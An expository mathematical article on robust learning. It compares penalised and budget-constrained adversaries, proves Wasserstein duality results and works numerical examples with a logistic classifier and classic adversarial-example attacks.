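# Penalised and constrained perturbations in robust learning: when the two describe the same worst-case loss

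## An adversary who pays and an adversary with a budget

Robust learning seeks models that keep working when their data change, either because someone tampers with the inputs or because the conditions that produced the data drift. Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters to make its average loss on a sample of data low, while robust training chooses them to keep the loss low even after an imagined adversary has altered the data to raise it. The adversary represents a maximisation problem and need not resemble any real attacker.

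An adversary without limits could ruin almost any model, so every robust method must limit the adversary, usually in one of two ways. The adversary may have a fixed budget for perturbations, or it may make any perturbation but have a penalty subtracted from the loss it causes. The two often describe the same worst case, but only under certain conditions, and it is easy to match a budget with a penalty of the wrong size or the wrong kind.

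### One classifier, one input

A data point $z = (x, y)$ consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The training loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on $z$ before anyone perturbs it. Take logistic regression with two input features, labels $+1$ and $-1$, and weights $w = (3, -4)$. The model predicts $+1$ when $w \cdot x$ is positive, and its loss is

$$\ell(w; (x, y)) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x}\right),$$

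the two-class form of cross-entropy, a common loss for classifiers. The quantity $y\, w \cdot x$ is the margin: positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is surer of it. The input $x = (1, 0.5)$ with label $+1$ has margin 1 and loss 0.313.

Suppose an adversary may move this input within a Euclidean radius of $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The most harmful move is directly opposite the weight vector, to $(0.76, 0.82)$. The margin becomes $-1$, the prediction flips, and the loss rises to 1.313. This is the supremum of the loss over all positions within the radius. The supremum of a set of values is its least upper bound, which equals the maximum if there is one. For example, the values $1 - 1/t$ for $t \ge 1$ have supremum 1 but no maximum. The distinction matters once an adversary may move points anywhere, because there may then be no placement that attains the supremum.

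How far the margin can fall depends on how one measures distance. The largest fall is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm $\lVert w \rVert_*$, which is the largest value of $w \cdot u$ over all vectors $u$ of length at most 1 in the chosen norm. Euclidean length is its own dual, so here the dual norm is 5 and the margin drops by 2. If the adversary can instead change each feature separately by up to 0.4 (the max norm), the dual norm is the sum of absolute weights, 7, and the loss reaches 1.953.

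Now put a price in place of the radius. The transport cost function $c(z, z_0)$ is what the adversary pays to move a data point from $z_0$ to $z$. It is never negative, it is zero for staying put, and it may be infinite for forbidden moves. The penalty weight $\gamma$ is the price per unit of cost. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the training loss at $z_0$ by the robust surrogate

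$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_{z} \{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ means a weaker adversary. If the penalty is $\gamma$ times the squared Euclidean distance and the label is held fixed, the adversary moves the example input by only about 0.09 when $\gamma = 10$. At $\gamma \approx 4.57$ the best move is 0.4, which takes the input to the same point as under the radius constraint. The surrogate there equals $1.313 - 4.57 \times 0.16 = 0.582$, so the penalty of 0.731 must be added back to recover the constrained adversary's loss.

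The example input was easy to solve because of the curvature of the objective, and describing that curvature takes a few more terms. A function is concave if no chord between two points of its graph rises above the graph, as with $\sqrt{t}$. It is strongly concave if it bends downward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, as $-t^2$ does. Such a function has at most one maximiser, and plain gradient ascent can find it. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a function can change per unit of distance. The logistic loss above has Lipschitz constant 5 in $x$ because its weight vector has length 5. A function is smooth if its gradient has a Lipschitz constant $L$. The example loss is smooth with $L = 25/4 = 6.25$, but $|t|$ is not smooth, because its slope jumps at zero.

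Sinha and colleagues' method requires the penalty's curvature to exceed the loss's maximum upward curvature, $L$, so that the loss minus the penalty is strongly concave. For squared distance the penalty's curvature is $2\gamma$, so the condition is $\gamma > L/2$, which is how *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) states it. In the example, $\gamma = 4.57$ is above the threshold of 3.125. Below the threshold, the objective may have several peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at one that isn't the highest.

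### Attacks with a penalty and attacks with a radius

Early attacks on neural networks came in both constrained and penalised versions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that makes a classifier output a chosen wrong label, with all pixel values kept in their legal range. Because solving this exactly is hard, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss on the wrong label, and searched over the weight. The weight sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for progress towards the wrong label. They point out that the penalised search would recover the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex, but the loss of a neural network in general is not, so the search may not find it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates both versions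 of this attack with squared Euclidean distance.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed a radius instead. Their fast gradient sign method replaces the loss near $x$ by its linear approximation and takes the most harmful step that the max norm allows:

$$x \;\to\; x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; (x, y))\right).$$

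Every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For logistic regression this step is exact, and it lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, by the same dual-norm calculation that gave 7 above. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error rate of a logistic regression rise from 1.6% to 99% on images of handwritten 3s and 7s, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

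They also trained against the attack, weighting the loss on clean and perturbed images equally. One network's error on images perturbed by the same one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. For a neural network, however, that attack only estimates the worst point within the radius. Later methods, such as projected-gradient adversarial training, take many smaller steps and search within the radius more thoroughly.

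### Moving a whole distribution

Training averages the loss over many data points. The nominal distribution $\hat P$ is the unperturbed one, usually the sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with weight $1/n$ on each point. An adversary could replace $\hat P$ with any other distribution $P$, so we need a rule for the cost of doing so. One such rule is optimal transport, which treats probability as mass and assigns a cost to moving it.

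A coupling of $\hat P$ and $P$ is a plan that states how much mass travels from each point of $\hat P$ to each point of $P$, such that the departures add up to $\hat P$ and the arrivals to $P$. Formally it is a joint distribution $\pi$ with those two marginals. The transport cost between distributions is the average cost under the cheapest plan:

$$W_c(P, \hat P) = \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z, z_0) \sim \pi}\,[c(z, z_0)].$$

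Let $\hat P$ have half its mass at 0 and half at 1 on a line, let $P$ have half at 1 and half at 3, and let $c$ be squared distance. One plan leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 3, for a total of $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 4.5$. Another moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 1 to 3, for a total of $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 4 = 2.5$. If a plan splits the mass at 0, moving an amount $m \in [0, \tfrac12]$ to 1 and the rest to 3, the total is $4.5 - 4m$, which is smallest at $m = \tfrac12$. So $W_c = 2.5$. The optimal plan moves all the mass because the square of one long distance is larger than the sum of the squares of two shorter distances that add up to it.

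Papers define the Wasserstein distance differently, which can mislead. Sinha and colleagues use the name for $W_c$ itself. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) uses the more common $p$-Wasserstein distance, which is the $p$-th root of $W_c$ when the cost is distance to the power $p$. Taking the root makes it a proper metric. In the example, the 2-Wasserstein distance is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. With squared distance as the cost, limiting $W_c$ to 0.16 is the same as limiting the 2-Wasserstein distance to 0.4. As $p$ grows, the $p$-Wasserstein distance approaches the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the length of the longest single move under the plan that keeps this move shortest. In the example, that length is 2.

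Operations researchers came to such problems differently, by studying decisions that must be made before the relevant facts are known. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In 1973 Soyster proposed dropping probabilities and guarding against the worst value in a set. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the probabilities but lets the adversary choose the distribution from a set, which early work defined by moments such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so such a set always contains implausible ones. A set of distributions close to the observed sample avoids this, since more data can justify shrinking it. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Pflug and Wozabal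 were the first to study the set defined by a transport budget, $W_c(P, \hat P) \le \rho$, in their 2007 work on choosing investment portfolios.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) studies the budget problem alongside its "soft-penalty counterpart", which penalises the adversary for transport instead of setting a budget.

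### Four adversaries

The adversary can thus perturb individual points or the whole distribution, and its perturbations can be either constrained or penalised. In the table, $d$ is the distance that defines the radius.

| Adversary's rule | Worst-case value at parameters $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| Move each data point by at most the radius $\varepsilon$ | $\frac1n \sum_i \sup_{z:\, d(z, z_i) \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; z)$ |
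| Pay $\gamma$ per unit of cost, separately for each data point | $\frac1n \sum_i \sup_{z} \{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_i)\}$ |
| Spend at most the budget $\rho$ over the whole distribution | $\sup_{P:\, W_c(P, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)]$ |
| Pay $\gamma$ per unit of cost for moving the whole distribution | $\sup_{P} \{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P, \hat P)\}$ |

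It is not obvious from the formulas which of these four have the same value, or for which $\gamma$, $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$. An adversary who acts on the distribution can split the mass of one data point among several destinations and trade damage at one point against damage at another. An adversary who handles each point alone can do neither. Under mild conditions, a duality theorem nevertheless shows that the two penalised adversaries have the same value, and recovers the budget value by minimising over the penalty coefficient.

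A second data point shows why a radius is harder to relate to the penalty. Add the input $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$ to the example. Its margin is 3 and its loss is only 0.049. With penalty $\gamma \approx 4.57$, the adversary still moves the original input by 0.4 but moves the new one by just 0.03, because its margin is large and a small push barely raises the loss. The worst-case map $T_\gamma$ sends each data point to a maximiser of $\ell - \gamma c$, and its average transport cost is the achieved budget, here $(0.16 + 0.001)/2 \approx 0.08$. An adversary with radius 0.4 would move both inputs by 0.4, giving an average transport cost of 0.16 and an average loss of 0.813.

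A budget adversary with the same 0.16 can raise the loss further. If it uses the whole budget on the original input, it can move that input by 0.57 and bring the average loss to at least 1.013. When the cost is squared distance, a budget of $\rho = \varepsilon^2$ allows every perturbation that a radius of $\varepsilon$ allows, so the worst-case loss under the budget is at least as high as under the radius. Stefansson and colleagues give the exact relation for linear regression with squared error and fixed labels. There, a budget on the 2-Wasserstein distance is equivalent to letting the adversary choose a separate radius $t_i$ for each data point, subject to a limit on the average of the $t_i^2$. Under the ∞-Wasserstein distance, every point gets the same radius.

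The adversary also incurs a transport cost $\kappa$ for changing a data point's label. All the calculations above set $\kappa$ to infinity, which allows the adversary to move inputs but not change labels.

The budget that matches a given penalty also depends on the model. Halving the weights of the example classifier to $(1.5, -2)$ leaves every prediction unchanged. But with $\gamma$ still at 4.57, the original input moves by 0.12 instead of 0.4, and the achieved budget falls from 0.08 to about 0.009. Training changes the weights at every step, so a fixed penalty does not hold the adversary to a fixed budget during training.

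## Why the penalised problem splits into one supremum per data point

Hold the model's parameters $\theta$ fixed for now, so that only the adversary has anything to choose. The two penalised adversaries then have the same value:

$$\sup_{P} \{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P, \hat P)\} \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{Z_0 \sim \hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0)].$$

The left-hand side ranges over every distribution on the data space, whereas the right-hand side needs one search per data point. A training algorithm can therefore process the right-hand side in small batches, like any other average loss. For a finite sample, the proof takes only a few lines.

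### Free destinations

The transport cost $W_c(P, \hat P)$ is an infimum over couplings, the plans for moving mass from $\hat P$ to $P$. The penalty subtracts this infimum, and subtracting a least value is the same as adding the greatest value of the negative:

$$-\gamma \inf_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(Z, Z_0)] = \sup_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\gamma\, c(Z, Z_0)].$$

The expected loss depends only on where the mass arrives. It is therefore the same under every plan that ends at $P$, and it can move inside the supremum. With $\Pi(P, \hat P)$ for the set of couplings, the adversary's problem becomes

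$$\sup_{P} \; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi(P, \hat P)} \mathbb{E}_{(Z, Z_0) \sim \pi}[\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma\, c(Z, Z_0)],$$

where $P$ ranges over the distributions at finite transport cost from $\hat P$.

Now $P$ matters only because the arrivals under $\pi$ must add up to it. Since the adversary also chooses $P$, this requirement doesn't restrict $\pi$. Choosing $P$ and then a plan that ends there is the same as choosing any plan that starts from $\hat P$ and taking $P$ to be wherever the mass lands. Each data point's mass can therefore be moved independently of the rest, unlike in the earlier example with mass at 0 and 1, where $P$ was given in advance and the points had to divide the destinations between them.

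For a sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a plan with free arrivals is just a list of $n$ distributions $q_1, \dots, q_n$, where $q_i$ describes where the mass of $z_i$ goes. The objective is

$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim q_i}[\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma\, c(Z, z_i)],$$

and no constraint ties one $q_i$ to another, so the adversary can maximise each term separately. An average over destinations cannot exceed the supremum over destinations. Conversely, $q_i$ may put all its mass on a single destination whose value is as close to the supremum as one likes. Each term therefore has supremum $\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i)$, which proves the equality. The argument also shows that an adversary who pays per unit of cost never gains by splitting the mass of a data point.

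If $\hat P$ has infinitely many data points, the last step exchanges a supremum with an expectation:

$$\sup_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{(Z, Z_0) \sim \pi}[\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma\, c(Z, Z_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{Z_0 \sim \hat P}\Big[\sup_{z} \{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, Z_0)\}\Big],$$

with $\pi$ ranging over all plans that start from $\hat P$. This is the interchangeability principle, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised equality holds at a given $\gamma > 0$ if and only if the principle does. The left-hand side can never be larger. For the reverse, one needs a plan that sends nearly every data point close to its best destination, and those infinitely many choices must fit together into a genuine probability distribution. Zhang and colleagues build such a plan by sorting data points into bands according to the value of $\phi_\gamma$, each band of a small width $\delta$. Within each band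 they take a plan whose destinations are all worth more than the band's lower edge. Glued together, the plans come within $\delta$ of the right-hand side.

Taking a supremum over uncountably many $z$ can destroy measurability, the technical condition under which a function has a well-defined expectation. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*, note that $\phi_\gamma$ need not be measurable in the usual (Borel) sense, but satisfies a weaker condition that still gives it an expectation under any $\hat P$. The principle holds for every finite sample. It also holds on any Polish space, a class that includes Euclidean space, so it is unlikely to fail in machine learning.

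### The surrogate as a lowered parabola

When the cost is squared Euclidean distance, each supremum can be pictured by lowering an upward-opening parabola $h + \gamma \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2$, centred at the data point $z_0$, until it touches the graph of the loss. The parabola lies on or above the graph exactly when $h \ge \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2$ for every $z$, so its lowest possible height $h$ is $\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0)$. The point of contact, if there is one, is $T_\gamma(z_0)$.

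Up to sign, this construction is the Moreau envelope from convex analysis. The Moreau envelope of a function $f$ is $\inf_z \{f(z) + \tfrac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2\}$, which smooths $f$ from below. Setting $f = -\ell$ and $\lambda = 1/(2\gamma)$ gives $-\phi_\gamma$. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) points out this link, with a slightly different convention for the parameter. Penalised training therefore replaces the loss with its upper envelope. As $\gamma$ grows, the quadratic penalty steepens and the envelope decreases towards the loss, unless the loss jumps upwards right next to the data point. In that case, the envelope at the data point decreases only to the value at the top of the jump.

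### From a price to a budget

Write $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$ for the worst-case loss under a transport budget $\rho$. For every $\rho > 0$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\rho) = \sup_{P:\, W_c(P, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;=\; \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \left\{\gamma \rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0)]\right\}.$$

One direction is immediate. If $P$ respects the budget, then $\gamma(\rho - W_c(P, \hat P))$ is not negative, and adding it to the expected loss gives

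$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \le \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P, \hat P) \le \gamma \rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0)].$$

Every penalty coefficient therefore gives a valid upper bound on the budget adversary's loss. It is harder to show that some coefficient makes the bound exact. To do this, Zhang and colleagues study how $\mathcal{L}$ depends on $\rho$.

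The function $\mathcal{L}$ is concave, whatever the shape of the loss. Take two distributions $P_0$ and $P_1$ with transport costs at most $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$, and consider the mixture $(1-t)P_0 + tP_1$ with $0 \le t \le 1$. Mixing their transport plans in the same proportions gives a plan for the mixture, so its transport cost is at most $(1-t)\rho_0 + t\rho_1$. Its expected loss is the same weighted average of the two expected losses. Taking the supremum over $P_0$ and $P_1$ shows that the worst-case loss at this averaged budget is at least the same weighted average of $\mathcal{L}(\rho_0)$ and $\mathcal{L}(\rho_1)$, which is what concavity requires.

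The concavity argument requires that the adversary be free to mix distributions. Kharitenko and colleagues study an adversary without this freedom, who must draw several values independently from one distribution. Suppose the nominal distribution is a point mass at 0, the cost is squared distance, and the loss for two draws is $\tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The expected loss is then the variance of the chosen distribution, which a budget of $\rho$ per draw limits to $\rho$. An adversary free to choose any joint distribution, with a total budget of $2\rho$, can place the pair at $(\sqrt\rho, -\sqrt\rho)$ and reach a loss of $2\rho$. The concavity argument fails for independent draws because a mixture of them is generally not independent, and the ordinary dual gives only an upper bound.

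The rest of the proof uses the Legendre transform, $h^*(s) = \sup_\rho \{s\rho - h(\rho)\}$. This is the amount by which one must lower a line of slope $s$ through the origin so that it lies below $h$. Applied to $-\mathcal{L}$ at slope $-\gamma$, it gives

$$(-\mathcal{L})^*(-\gamma) = \sup_{\rho \ge 0} \{\mathcal{L}(\rho) - \gamma\rho\} = \sup_P \{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(P, \hat P)\} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0)].$$

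The middle equality holds because the penalty is $\gamma$ times the budget, and the smallest budget that allows the adversary to use $P$ is $W_c(P, \hat P)$. The last equality is the penalised equality.

So the line $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\phi_\gamma]$ is the lowest line of slope $\gamma$ that lies above the graph of $\mathcal{L}$. A concave function on $[0, \infty)$ is continuous at every $\rho > 0$, and wherever it is continuous it equals the lower envelope of all such lines. Taking the lowest of them at a given $\rho$ is a second Legendre transform, and it returns $\mathcal{L}(\rho)$. Some $\gamma$ attains the minimum, since $\gamma\rho$ grows without limit while the average surrogate never falls below the unperturbed loss. If $\mathcal{L}$ is infinite, both sides are. (At $\gamma = 0$ an infinite transport cost also calls for a convention about zero times infinity, which becomes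 important once label changes have a price.)

If $\mathcal{L}$ is differentiable at $\rho$, its slope there is the optimal $\gamma$, the extra loss that the adversary could cause per unit of added budget.

### What earlier proofs assumed

Earlier versions of the budget equality put stronger conditions on the loss, the cost or the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, consider a ball around a training sample and turn the problem into a finite convex program, in many cases a linear one. Their loss is a maximum of finitely many concave functions, so it can have kinks but cannot curve smoothly upwards as the logistic loss does. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021), in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep similar conditions on the loss but allow more general convex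 costs.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016) allow any nominal distribution in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. They first prove duality on compact subsets of the data space and then let the subsets grow. For the $n$-th subset, they reserve a fraction $1/n$ of the budget for the mass outside it, so that the transport plan combining the two parts stays within the full budget.

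Gao and Kleywegt instead construct an almost optimal adversary. When the penalty multiplier is slightly above its optimal value, the best perturbations are smaller in total than the constraint allows, and when it is slightly below, they are larger. A mixture of the two can meet the constraint exactly, and its loss approaches the dual value as both multipliers approach the optimum.

In the table, a function is upper semi-continuous if it takes the higher value wherever it jumps, and lower semi-continuous if it takes the lower one.

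| Source | Nominal distribution | Transport cost function | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | a sample | a norm | maximum of finitely many concave functions |
| Zhen and colleagues | discrete | convex | maximum of finitely many concave functions |
| Blanchet and Murthy | any, on a Polish space | lower semi-continuous | upper semi-continuous |
| Gao and Kleywegt | any, on a Polish space | a power of a metric | upper semi-continuous (arbitrary in the 2023 journal version, according to Zhang and colleagues) |
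| Sinha and colleagues | any, on a subset of Euclidean space | continuous | continuous |
| Zhang and colleagues | any for which interchangeability holds | any measurable | any measurable |

Even the most general version excludes a budget of zero. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample with a single data point at 0, cost $|x|$, and a loss that is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 everywhere else. With no budget the adversary cannot move the point, so $\mathcal{L}(0) = 0$, but with any positive budget it can move the point slightly and cause a loss of 1. The surrogate at 0 is $\sup_{x \neq 0}\{1 - \gamma|x|\} = 1$ for every $\gamma$, so the dual formula also gives 1 at $\rho = 0$.

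The jump at the data point causes this failure. The formula can also fail at $\rho = 0$ if the cost grows too slowly at large distances. When the loss outgrows every multiple of the cost, as $x^4$ outgrows $x^2$, the surrogate is infinite for every penalty weight. This is correct for a positive budget, since the adversary can send a tiny fraction of the mass very far away and cause unlimited loss, but with no budget the true value is the unperturbed loss. Gao and Kleywegt show that the equality extends to $\rho = 0$ for an upper semi-continuous loss that doesn't outgrow the cost.

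Convex optimisation gives a general reason to expect difficulty at $\rho = 0$. Many duality theorems require a Slater point, a feasible choice that satisfies the inequality constraints strictly. When $\rho > 0$, leaving all the data in place is such a choice, because the perturbation then has size 0, which is less than $\rho$. When $\rho = 0$, no choice satisfies the constraint strictly. Zhen and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with the set $\{0\}$, which has no Slater point when written as $x^2 \le 0$.

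The gap at zero doesn't matter for most losses in machine learning. Zhang and colleagues show that $\mathcal{L}$ is continuous at 0 if the increase in loss is at most some continuous concave function of the cost that equals 0 at zero cost. When the cost $t$ is squared distance and the loss has Lipschitz constant $K$, the function $K\sqrt{t}$ meets this condition.

### The achieved budget is an exact match

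Suppose that at price $\gamma > 0$ every data point has a best destination $T_\gamma(z_i)$. The penalised adversary then spends the achieved budget

$$\hat\rho = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n c(T_\gamma(z_i), z_i).$$

Sinha and colleagues show that no other adversary with this budget can do more damage:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat\rho) \;=\; \gamma\hat\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) \;=\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; T_\gamma(z_i)).$$

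The first equality holds because the average surrogate plus $\gamma\hat\rho$ is an upper bound on $\mathcal{L}(\hat\rho)$ for any penalty weight $\gamma$, and moving each $z_i$ to $T_\gamma(z_i)$ attains this bound without exceeding the budget. The second follows from the definition of the surrogate, with the penalty added back.

In the earlier example with two logistic data points and $\gamma \approx 4.57$, the achieved budget was about 0.080. The average loss rises to 0.685, the most any adversary can achieve with that budget, even by splitting mass. If both points instead moved the same distance using the same budget, each would move by 0.284, and the average loss would reach only 0.555.

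A penalised adversary therefore behaves like a radius adversary with a separate radius for each data point. Among all destinations whose penalty is no larger than that of $T_\gamma(z_i)$, none has a higher loss. If one did, its loss minus its penalty would also be higher, and $T_\gamma(z_i)$ would not be the maximiser.

As with the radius earlier, a budget of $\rho$ allows every move that a common limit of $\rho$ on the cost of each move allows, so

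$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z:\, c(z, z_i) \le \rho} \ell(\theta; z) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\rho) \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) \quad \text{for every } \gamma \ge 0.$$

Sinha and colleagues propose computing the right-hand side on test data to certify that no attack within the common limit can raise the average loss above that value. The certificate can be loose, because the distributional adversary may also split a point's mass and move some points beyond the common limit. The common limit also has its own duality theorem, in which the longest single move replaces the average cost.

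### A gain from splitting mass

Let the loss be 1 if $|x| \ge 1$ and 0 otherwise. The only data point is at 0, the cost of moving it to $x$ is $x^2$, and the budget is $\rho = 0.25$. If the point has to move as a whole, it can move at most 0.5, where the loss is still 0.

An adversary who may split mass sends a quarter of it to $x = 1$ and leaves the rest at 0. The transport cost is $0.25 \cdot 1 = 0.25$, and the expected loss is 0.25. The surrogate at 0 is the larger of 0 (stay) and $1 - \gamma$ (go to 1), so the dual objective is $0.25\gamma + \max(0, 1 - \gamma)$. It falls from 1 at $\gamma = 0$ to 0.25 at $\gamma = 1$, then rises. Its minimum equals the expected loss of 0.25, so by duality the adversary cannot do better.

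No choice of $\gamma$ reproduces the single-point value of 0 at this budget, because the dual objective never goes below 0.25. Nor does any $\gamma$ make the penalised adversary choose a single move with a transport cost of 0.25. The adversary moves all the mass when $\gamma < 1$, for a transport cost of 1, and moves none when $\gamma > 1$. At $\gamma = 1$, moving, staying and any mixture of the two are equally good.

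The single-point value, as a function of the budget $\rho$, jumps from 0 to 1 at $\rho = 1$. The distributional value is $\min(\rho, 1)$, the smallest concave function above that step. At each budget, the dual formula takes the lowest value among the straight lines that lie above the step. Every such line is at least $\rho$ for budgets between 0 and 1, so the dual formula cannot match the single-point value there.

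The discrepancy shrinks as the number of data points grows. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for a sample of $n$ points, there is one that splits the mass of at most one point. If the adversary sends all of that point's mass to the destination with the lower transport cost, it stays within budget, and the expected loss falls by at most $1/n$ of the difference between the losses at the two destinations. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a sample of 10,000, this reduction is at most 0.0001. The example above is extreme because its only data point is the one that splits. Gao and Kleywegt also show that splitting brings no gain if the loss is concave in the data and the transport cost is convex.

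Zhang and colleagues derive the general form of the surrogate for losses that equal 1 on a set of bad outcomes and 0 elsewhere. With transport cost $d^p$ for a distance $d$, the surrogate is $\max(0, 1 - \gamma D^p)$, where $D$ is the distance from the data point to the bad set, so the loss rises gradually near the bad set instead of jumping from 0 to 1. They also show that the probability of a bad outcome stays within a limit $\beta$ under every allowed distribution if moving the nearest fraction $\beta$ of the data into the bad set would use at least the whole transport budget. Here, moving the nearest quarter of the mass has a transport cost of 0.25, which equals the adversary's budget.

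### A gain from unequal radii

The second example does not split into one problem per data point. It has two data points at $x = 0$ whose losses increase linearly in $x$, with slope 1 for one and slope 3 for the other. The adversary cannot change these slopes. The cost is $x^2$ and the budget is $\rho = 0.04$.

If both points move by the same distance, they move by $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$. The losses rise by 0.2 and 0.6, or 0.40 on average. Moving a point slightly further from distance $r$ increases its squared distance by $2r$ per unit of distance. At $r = 0.2$, the loss therefore rises by $1/0.4 = 2.5$ per unit of squared distance at the shallow point and $3/0.4 = 7.5$ at the steep one. The adversary can raise the total loss by moving the steep point further and the shallow point less, while keeping the total squared distance fixed.

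The shifting stops when both points offer the same return, and that common return is $\gamma$. A point with slope $s$ then moves by $s/(2\gamma)$ at a cost of $s^2/(4\gamma^2)$. The average cost equals the budget when

$$\frac{1}{4\gamma^2} \cdot \frac{1^2 + 3^2}{2} = 0.04, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{31.25} \approx 5.59.$$

The shallow point moves by 0.089 and the steep one by 0.268. Their losses rise by 0.089 and 0.805, an average of 0.447. The entire gain over 0.40 comes from splitting the same budget unevenly.

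### Small perturbations

Over short distances every smooth loss is nearly linear, so the arithmetic of this example carries over to other models. The following derivation assumes squared Euclidean cost and a loss whose gradient in $z$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $g_i$ be that gradient at $z_i$. Replacing the loss near $z_i$ by its linear approximation turns the surrogate into

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) \approx \ell(\theta; z_i) + \sup_u \{g_i \cdot u - \gamma \lVert u \rVert^2\} = \ell(\theta; z_i) + \frac{\lVert g_i \rVert^2}{4\gamma},$$

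with the best move at $u = g_i/(2\gamma)$. Smoothness limits the error. For $\gamma > L/2$, the exact increase lies between $\lVert g_i \rVert^2/(4\gamma + 2L)$ and $\lVert g_i \rVert^2/(4\gamma - 2L)$.

Substituting the approximation into the budget formula and minimising over $\gamma$ gives the increase in loss for a given budget. For a common radius $\varepsilon$, each point moves by $\varepsilon$ along its gradient. To leading order, the three rules add the following to the average training loss.

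| Adversary's rule | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|
| Price $\gamma$ | $\frac{1}{4\gamma} \cdot \frac1n \sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2$ |
| Budget $\rho$ | $\sqrt{\rho}\, \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2}$ |
| Common radius $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon \cdot \frac1n \sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert$ |

The error is at most $L\rho/2$ for the budget and at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$ for the radius. If the cost is the square of some other norm and the radius is measured in that same norm, the dual norm of the gradient replaces its Euclidean norm.

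With $\rho = \varepsilon^2$, the budget adversary raises the average loss by more than the radius adversary does, by a factor equal to the root-mean-square gradient norm divided by the mean gradient norm. These two quantities are equal only if all data points have equally steep losses. Otherwise, their squares differ by the variance of the gradient norms. In the example with slopes 1 and 3, the factor is $\sqrt5/2$. The two logistic data points have gradients of length 1.34 and 0.24, so a radius of 0.01 adds about 0.0079 to the average loss, while a budget of 0.0001 adds about 0.0097.

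In training, using a fixed penalty coefficient penalises the squared gradient norm, so a few data points with very steep losses can dominate the added term. With a fixed radius, each point contributes to that term in proportion to its gradient norm.

### When the model is also free

So far, $\theta$ has been fixed. Training also minimises over $\theta$, and the penalised and constrained problems are then no longer interchangeable. The argument below is again a direct derivation from the budget equality.

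Let $\theta^*$ minimise the worst-case loss at budget $\rho$, and let $\gamma^*$ be its optimal penalty coefficient. Then $\theta^*$ also minimises the average surrogate at $\gamma^*$. Suppose some other $\theta'$ had a lower average surrogate at $\gamma^*$. Adding $\gamma^*\rho$ to each average surrogate gives the worst-case loss of $\theta^*$ and an upper bound on the worst-case loss of $\theta'$. The worst-case loss of $\theta'$ would then be lower than that of $\theta^*$, which contradicts the choice of $\theta^*$. So penalised training can in principle find every solution to the budget problem, given the right penalty coefficient.

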